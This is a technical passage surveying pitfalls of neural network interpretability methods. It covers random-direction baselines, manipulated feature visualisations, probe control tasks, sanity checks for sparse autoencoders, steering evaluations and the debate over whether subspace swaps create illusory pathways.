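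Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether top examples are evidence that single units are special. They sorted held-out images by the activation of a single unit, then by the projection of the layer's activations onto a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a round stroke at the top. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to have something in common. They concluded that units were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. They judged the images by eye and didn't count how many directions had top images with a common theme.

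In the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, random directions matched far fewer concepts than AlexNet's filters did. This seems to contradict the result of Szegedy and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked for any theme in a few top images and could choose the theme after seeing the images. Bau and colleagues required the top 0.5% of activations to overlap the labelled pixels of a concept on a fixed list. A direction whose top images all show round white objects passes the first test, but it fails the second if the list has no such concept or if the theme holds for ten images and disappears in the next thousand.

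A longer version of the rotation study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), compared the best filter for a concept with the best direction in the rotated layer. For most concepts, the filter had the higher IoU and its top image patches matched the concept better. Random directions can therefore have coherent top images and still be worse than filters at detecting a named concept.

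Coherent top images are common because networks tend to place similar inputs close together. Suppose a layer has three clusters of texts, and we project them onto an arbitrary direction, (0.8, 0.6):

| Cluster | Centre | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| Football | (1, 3) | 2.6 |
| Law | (−2, −1) | −2.2 |

If the scores within each cluster vary by only about 0.1, the ten highest-scoring texts are all about cooking. Someone who saw only those ten would call this a cooking direction, although football texts score almost as high. In a data set without cooking texts, the top ten would all be about football.

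### Top sentences that change with the data set

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this pattern in a real model. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four data sets through BERT and recorded the final layer's vector at the marker that opens each input. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

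To see how common such patterns were, the researchers showed sets of ten sentences to pairs of annotators, who didn't know whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

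Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so the top sentences did have something in common. But units were no better than random directions, and units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four data sets. These units are coordinates of a layer's output, which has no privileged basis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions. Neither result rules out special axes in a language model's MLP neurons.

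Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing patterns partly to the data. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's data set with high accuracy, so each data set occupied its own region of the space. Within a region, the top sentences for a direction also resembled close neighbours more when the direction had a pattern. The overlap score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, where 1 would mean identical distributions of similarity. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are so low that clustering may be only part of the explanation.

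Unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units. The patterns still changed when the researchers removed the outliers. The results also depended on the annotators, some of whom found patterns far more readily than others.

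Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers divided each unit's range of activation into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single data set, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four data sets, compared with about 0.06% expected if the trends in each were unrelated. A small share of the relationships therefore seem to hold generally, though finding them took the whole range of activations and several data sets.

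Using a varied corpus is only a partial check. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next word, and drew each neuron's top prompts from a corpus made up of many smaller collections. Every neuron's top prompts came from at least two of these collections. The paper acknowledges that a neuron's top prompts could still all come from one kind of text, if the neuron is most active there. Another check is to score a description on randomly chosen text as well as on top examples, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* did for its latents.

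### Changing the pictures without changing the behaviour

Someone with access to a network's weights can also change what its units appear to detect. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) manipulated the synthetic images that activation maximisation produces. These images differ so much from photographs that components added to the network can change them while leaving its processing of photographs almost unaffected. They made activation maximisation produce arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, for the output units of an image classifier, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they made all 512 units of one layer yield nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

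In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) instead changed which natural images activated filters most. They retrained AlexNet to keep its outputs while weakening each filter's activations on its original top ten images. In the last convolutional layer, almost all of the top images they displayed were replaced by others, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, goldfish appeared among the top images of many filters unrelated to fish.

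Most of this change was in the highest activations. The rank correlation between a filter's activations before and after retraining averaged 0.53 in the first version and 0.65 in the goldfish version, although it was close to zero for some filters. The researchers also checked whether each filter's old behaviour had moved to another filter, and found little sign of it.

The same approach can hide a bias. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet so that the top images of units related to people were more evenly balanced between men and women. The network's predictions remained about as biased as before, so an inspector who relied on the top images would have been wrongly reassured.

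Top images and synthetic images can be used to check each other. After Nanfack and colleagues changed the top images, the synthetic ones stayed largely the same, and one filter's synthetic image suggested cats, although most of its top images were goldfish. An inspector could treat such a mismatch as a warning. But the researchers hadn't tried to change both kinds of image at once, so a match doesn't rule out manipulation.

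Synthetic images can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations from a synthetic image of a class with those from photographs of the same class, layer by layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. A synthetic "cat" can therefore activate the cat output without activating most of the earlier units that photographs of cats activate.

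They also prove a limit on how well we can predict a unit's activation on a new image from its highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule based on the same information can guarantee a smaller error, and none can reliably tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and Borowski's experiment with synthetic images showed that actual units are often more predictable.

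### Probes that memorise their labels

A probe can be accurate because the activations represent the concept or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, distinguished these cases for part-of-speech tagging by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always be tagged as an adverb and "table" as a verb. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

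The researchers tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training sentences or a penalty on large weights could each improve selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve it.

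It matters that a word gets the same random tag every time. If each occurrence had a fresh random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out text, however good it was at memorising. A 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but describes the control more loosely as random labels for inputs.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the best model for such a task is a lookup table, which returns each word's label from the training set and guesses the most common label for new words. In real language, a word's label can depend on context, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily the probe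 can identify words from the activations and on its capacity to memorise.

### Probes that detect something correlated

A word's identity is a good clue to its part of speech, so a probe can do well on the real task without detecting grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to link the vector for "walk" with "verb", whatever role the word has in the sentence. To see how much this matters, Hewitt and Liang compared two sets of activations from ELMo's layers with one from an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. All three rows are for a linear probe.

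| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The untrained network came within a percentage point of the best result, so nearly all of the 97.2% is possible without any learned use of context. Probes are slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, which earlier studies took to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But words are also easier to identify from the first layer, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that its advantage may come from probes that use word identity, and that probes on the second layer rely more on what ELMo has learned about grammar.

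The larger probe often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural proper nouns, which suggests that it combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is part of a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often.

A control task can't catch every confound. If nearly all the positive reviews in a data set are about films and the negative ones about restaurants, a linear probe may detect the topic and still have high selectivity. Researchers need test texts in which the topic and the concept vary independently, or a baseline that uses only the suspected clue. The bag-of-words baseline in *AxBench* measured how well concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with random networks, including milder versions that randomise only some of the layers or use a partly trained model. For probing,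 this test removed some false findings and made others look much weaker.

### Directions that depend on the negative examples

A difference in means depends as much on the examples without the concept (the negatives) as on those with it. Suppose unit 1 rises by 2 when a text is about a person, and unit 2 rises by 2 when it is about politics. Texts about politicians then have activations (2, 2). The table shows the direction that each choice of negatives gives, scaled down to whole numbers, and how four kinds of text score on it.

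| Negative examples | Direction | Politician | Footballer | Election law | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Footballers | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Election law | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each direction perfectly separates politicians from its own negatives, but the last two are at right angles to each other. Using footballers as negatives gives a politics direction, which scores election law the same as politicians, while using election law gives a person direction. Using all three kinds of negatives in equal numbers gives (1, 1) again, and a threshold of 2.67, halfway between the average scores of the politicians and the negatives, separates politicians from everything else in the table.

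Real networks have many more such properties, and no list of negatives can cover them all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies that found concept-based explanations inconsistent and highly variable. A practical check is to compute the direction with several sets of negatives and test each version on the others' negatives. A direction that detects the concept in every case is less likely to depend on one accidental contrast.

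### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An SAE can produce latents with clear descriptions even when the network it is trained on has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for the trained and random versions. The AUROC was close to 0.5 in a control that gave each word a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

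The difference between trained and random models was larger for small models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer model. A study of chess models also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because it is already sparse, in that any one word is absent from most passages.

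A random layer can preserve that sparsity. Suppose the input vector is a sum of word directions, **x** = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …, with most of the strengths *z*ᵢ equal to zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix **W** gives

**Wx** = *z*₁(**Wd**₁) + *z*₂(**Wd**₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and most are still zero. An SAE could therefore find a latent for a word even if the network has done nothing useful with it. This argument is exact only for a linear layer, but in toy experiments, small random networks with ReLUs also preserved the sparse structure and may have increased it.

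The latents from trained and random models did differ in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, because many latents were active on only one or a few tokens. A description as simple as "the word 'river'" can get an excellent score, so interpreting the score also requires a measure of what kind of concept the latent detects.

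### Random parts and repeated training

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another, they froze the encoder weights at theirs. In a third, they let the decoder directions change, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The results below are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the type of SAE varies between rows.

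| Test | Fully trained | Limited change | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact but not others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The most damaging result is for single latents, where an SAE with random decoder directions did as well as a trained one. Guessing would score 0.50. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The other tests distinguished the fully trained SAE from SAEs with completely random parts.

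Most of the closest matches come from the version with limited change. This version is less random than it sounds, because the SAE can still learn a great deal. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

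Another check is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and see which latents reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

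The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower frequency.

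A latent that doesn't reappear in another SAE can still be meaningful. The unstable latents from different SAEs lay in much the same subspace, so the SAEs may have divided the same information along different axes. If so, researchers can rely on the subspace but not on a label for any single latent in it.

### Controls for each method

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the concept. Testing that requires an intervention, and swapping subspaces can also produce misleading results, as the next section explains.

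| Method | Possible false finding | Control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | A theme that random directions also have, or that holds in only one data set | Random directions, several data sets, examples from the whole range | Relevant inputs may be missing from every data set |
| Synthetic images | A picture unrelated to the unit's behaviour on natural images | Comparison with natural images, in earlier layers too | Someone may have altered both kinds of image |
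| Probes | Memorised labels or a correlated concept | Random labels for each word, random networks, test data without the correlation | Nobody may have thought of the real confound |
| Difference in means | Another property that separates the two sets | Several sets of negative examples | All the sets may share the same accidental difference |
| SAE latents | A clear description that reflects only the input text, or a chance match among many latents | Random networks, SAEs with random parts, repeated training | An unstable latent may still be part of a real subspace |

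## Intervention tests on directions and latents

Suppose a latent is active whenever a text mentions Paris. Later layers may use it to produce the word "France", or they may ignore it, and its activations look the same either way. Setting the latent to zero can distinguish these cases, because the model should get worse at naming the country only if later layers depend on the latent.

If an intervention doesn't change the output, the network may still use the direction or latent being tested. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, and some that are normally inactive can take over when researchers remove the usual ones. A change in the output can also mislead, because the intervention may produce activations that never occur on ordinary inputs. Steering is particularly prone to this because it often sets a latent far above its usual level. Swapping in a value from another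 input keeps that value within its normal range, but its combination with the rest of the activation vector can still be abnormal.

### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that mainly reflect the text a model has read from latents that mainly affect the text it writes. To tell them apart, they first find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction seems to promote. They use the logit lens, which multiplies the normalised direction by the matrix the model uses to compute its logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token.

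The input score is the share of the latent's peak-activation tokens, drawn from 20 to 100 sentences, that are also among those 20 tokens.

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and increase the latent's activation by ten times the highest activation of any latent on that prompt. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p*, and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, they compute

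*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) *p*, and output score = *P*(steered) − *P*(unsteered).

For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in that token's probability. The score requires no labelled examples.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. One early latent, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A late latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength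 produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

They then used the output score to filter the latents in *AxBench*, the steering benchmark where latents had done badly. The first and last two rows of the table are *AxBench*'s own results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
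| Latents with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over *AxBench*'s figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the stricter filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from other changes, which may include the sample of instructions and the model that judged the answers. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter. The output score identifies latents that steer well, but it doesn't provide one for those concepts.

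Later work also finds that statistics computed without intervening on the model do not reliably predict the effects of steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour was not the best strategy. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe's often steered about as well, which could happen if the autoencoder had split one concept among them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected directions by the size of a coefficient and then steered along them. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and it had the wrong sign for between 21% and 50% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

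### Latents matched to tags

Jørgensen and Hansen came to a more favourable view of detection scores. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. A latent selects a post if it is active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. If *R* is the latent's recall and *F* is the share of posts without the tag that it selects, its calibrated F1 score is

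2*R* / (1 + *R* + *F*(1 − π₀)/π₀).

π₀ is an assumed share of posts with the tag. Using the same π₀ for every tag makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001, which multiplies *F* by 999 and penalises false alarms heavily. A latent that selects 80% of baseball posts and 1% of the others scores 0.14, while one that selects 20% of baseball posts and 0.01% of the others scores 0.31. With π₀ = 0.5, the scores would be 0.88 and 0.33. Jørgensen and Hansen think a low π₀ helps because people often leave secondary topics out of their tags, which means that many apparent false alarms are posts that do discuss the topic.

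They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights, though as a group they steered less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations do little to predict which latents steer well.

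Part of the explanation may be that *AxBench* relied on poor descriptions. A latent that reliably produces text about baseball gets no credit if its description says "team management". Poor descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because Jørgensen and Hansen also tested their selected latents under the original descriptions from Neuronpedia, the public catalogue. Those latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output score.

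The choice of concepts probably matters more. *AxBench* starts with a fixed list of concepts and needs a latent for each one. Choosing those latents by AUROC on labelled texts did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and ignore tags that no latent fitted. Their results show that some latents both detect a topic and produce it, but they don't show that a detection score will find such a latent for any given concept. Their tags may also be easier than *AxBench*'s longer descriptions, since prompting scored higher on them too.

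They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, trying 20 values on 20 instructions and using cross-validation to score the result. By their account, *AxBench* used one strength for all latents, which could be a serious handicap. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that latents whose decoder directions have many close neighbours need much less strength than isolated latents to change whether a model refuses a request. Arad and colleagues also tuned the strength for each concept, which may be another reason their unfiltered latents did better than *AxBench*'s.

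The judge's ratings add some noise. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a latent labelled "training" that made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", meaning muscle growth. The judge gave it no credit for the concept. A latent for China made the model answer a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer got full marks for the concept but an overall score of zero because it ignored the question. Jørgensen and Hansen also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a published set of autoencoders.

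### The same latent in different contexts

A latent that clearly affects the output may not have the same effect each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of removing one latent in many contexts. It also cites Arad and colleagues' finding that selection by activation can miss latents that produce the desired change.

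Removing a latent always shifts the activation vector along the same decoder direction, by an amount that depends on how active the latent was. The later layers are not linear, however, so the resulting change in the logits can point in a different direction in each context. Hoang and colleagues scale each change to length 1, giving vectors **v**₁, …, **v**ₙ, and compute the average cosine similarity between different contexts:

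*C* = Σ **v**ᵢ · **v**ₖ / (*n*(*n* − 1)), summed over all *i* ≠ *k*.

A model with a vocabulary of only "apple", "car" and "tree" might have a latent that helps it copy a word from earlier in the text. Removing the latent lowers the logit of whichever word the model should copy, so the logit changes for the three words are (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). *C* is 0, even though every removal makes the correct word less likely. If removing a latent always lowered only the logit of "France", *C* would be 1.

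The experiments used three kinds of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One group of latents was active on at least 90% of examples in tasks where the right answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. In one task, removing nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Yet of the 239 latents selected across all tasks and autoencoders, only three changed the logits in a consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

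The other group helped the model recall which country a city is in. Depending on the type of autoencoder, 14% to 36% of the latents with enough data had effects with some low-dimensional structure. But only 25 of 10,632 (about 0.2%) had a single consistent direction.

The 99.8% of latents that scored low could still be useful for steering. The similarity measure covers the whole vocabulary, so a latent could promote the words for its concept in every context and still score low if its effects on other words varied. Hoang and colleagues also removed latents at their normal activations, whereas steering adds much larger amounts. Their results still explain why one fixed direction may work poorly for an operation such as copying, where the right change to the output depends on the prompt.

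### Tests on known causal variables

Most steering tests check whether a topic appears in free-form text. A stricter test replaces part of a base prompt's activations with those from a source prompt, as described earlier, and checks whether the answer changes exactly as predicted.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to test whether a method can separate the attributes of an entity, such as a city or a Nobel laureate. For example, replacing the "continent" part of the activations for Paris with the same part from Tokyo should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from Europe to Asia, but shouldn't change the answer to "People in Paris speak". The cause score is the share of answers that change as intended, the isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two.

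A swap that did nothing would still have an overall score of 50%, the average of a cause score of 0% and an isolation score of 100%, provided the model had answered every prompt correctly to begin with. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on entities or prompt wordings that the methods had not trained on.

| Method | What it searches | New entities | New wordings |
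|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Any subspace | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask | Original coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Any subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Mask trained for isolation too | Original coordinates | 53.7% | 53.9% |
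| DAS trained for isolation too | Any subspace | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The latents and principal components did no better than leaving the model unchanged. But Huang and colleagues selected them with a linear classifier, while the masks and DAS were trained directly on the effects of swaps, so the ranking reflects the selection procedure as well as the axes. The last two rows give the fairest comparison of axes, because both methods were trained for the same goals. Allowing any subspace, instead of only the original coordinates, added 6 points on new entities and 12 on new wordings.

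Some attributes were hard to separate with every method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude also changed together. A low score can therefore result from how the model stores the attributes, not only from a failure of the search.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared latents with other axes more fairly in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the inside of networks. They trained the same kind of mask on original coordinates, principal components and latents to make swaps have the predicted effect. Their variables include the position of the right answer in a list of choices and the carried digit in addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping only the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source's ones digits, 0 and 7, produce no carry.

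The table shows the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect in Llama-3.1-8B. In each cell, the first number is the average over layers and the second is the result for the best layer.

| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | Latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 / 83 | 68 / 80 | 62 / 74 | 64 / 72 | 53 / 62 |
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 / 91 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 74 | 58 / 65 | 46 / 68 |
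| Answer position, science questions | 74 / 84 | 69 / 82 | 72 / 83 | 55 / 67 | 47 / 72 |
| Carried digit | 54 / 65 | 47 / 58 | 37 / 56 | 38 / 55 | 35 / 45 |

DAS did best on all four variables, and the original coordinates beat the latents on each. Since the masks were trained with the same objective, a poor choice of latents alone is unlikely to explain the latents' lower scores. The autoencoders were general-purpose ones published by other researchers, and they might have done better if trained on text like that in the tests.

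Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, and most of their coordinates come from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. We therefore can't infer from the results how MLP neurons would compare with latents. It is still surprising that these coordinates did better than latents trained to represent single concepts. However, a mask can select hundreds of coordinates, so it can succeed even if no single coordinate represents the variable.

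The comparison also depends on the variable. When the variable was the final answer letter, swapping the whole vector worked 100% of the time in the best layer, because by then the vector contained the answer. This result provides little evidence about which axes are best. By contrast, no method found the carried digit reliably, and in Gemma-2-2B the results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry at all, or may represent it in a way that linear methods can't find.

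Later entries to the benchmark improved on these results, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from methods that use nonlinear functions. But these methods are flexible, which makes their success weaker evidence.

### Can a swap create the pathway it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raise a more basic objection. A subspace swap can produce exactly the predicted output through a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally.

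They illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 would affect the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
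|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with unit 1 swapped | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with unit 2 swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with unit 3 swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base swapped along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap changes the output to 5 without changing unit 3. The difference between the two inputs comes from unit 1, and the swap transfers half of it to unit 2, which affects the output. No ordinary input gives unit 2 an activation of 2. A search based only on the output would rate this direction as highly as unit 3.

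Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a text such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". It does this partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this order, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream. They measured how far each swap closed the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average, which was the aim of the swap.

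| What they swapped | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 47% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 128% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although swapping the entire layer had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that could not influence the layer's output. Both results fit the pattern in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so they accept it as a real representation of name order. They think false pathways are less likely in the residual stream, where *RAVEL* and most of *MIB*'s tests make their swaps.

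They also prove that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the network's weights. This could explain why researchers were earlier able to edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it. The edit may have opened a new pathway instead of changing an existing one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Ordinary inputs produce activations in only part of the available space, and that part need not avoid directions that later weights ignore. A real representation can therefore fail the check. They apply the check to unit 3 of the toy network, the unit that Makelov and colleagues treat as correct. Removing the ignored part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so four-fifths of the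 effect is lost.

This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the subspace that the vector spans, which requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length makes the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, so the swap keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their case, but here it removes the discrepancy. Even with rescaling, the check can't distinguish the genuine direction from the dormant pathway in a network with a single output. Removing the ignored part of (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves a vector along the same line as the first shortened vector, so that swap also gives 5. The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP layer, where the output has 768 dimensions and different directions can leave different remainders.

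They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Intervening on the direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything, since their own work with DAS often reaches about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the size of the logit gap is a better measure. Several parts of the model contribute to the choice of name, so one part could produce half the shift needed to change the answer, and three such parts together would usually change it.

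The two groups also disagree about what counts as a representation. One could equally describe the toy network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, with two signals that normally cancel and a third that reaches the output. On that description, the swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes one of the cancelling signals without the other, and so reveals real structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network allows this reading, because rotating its hidden axes exchanges the two directions' roles. They find it implausible for real models, since nearly every MLP layer between two parts that exchange information would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

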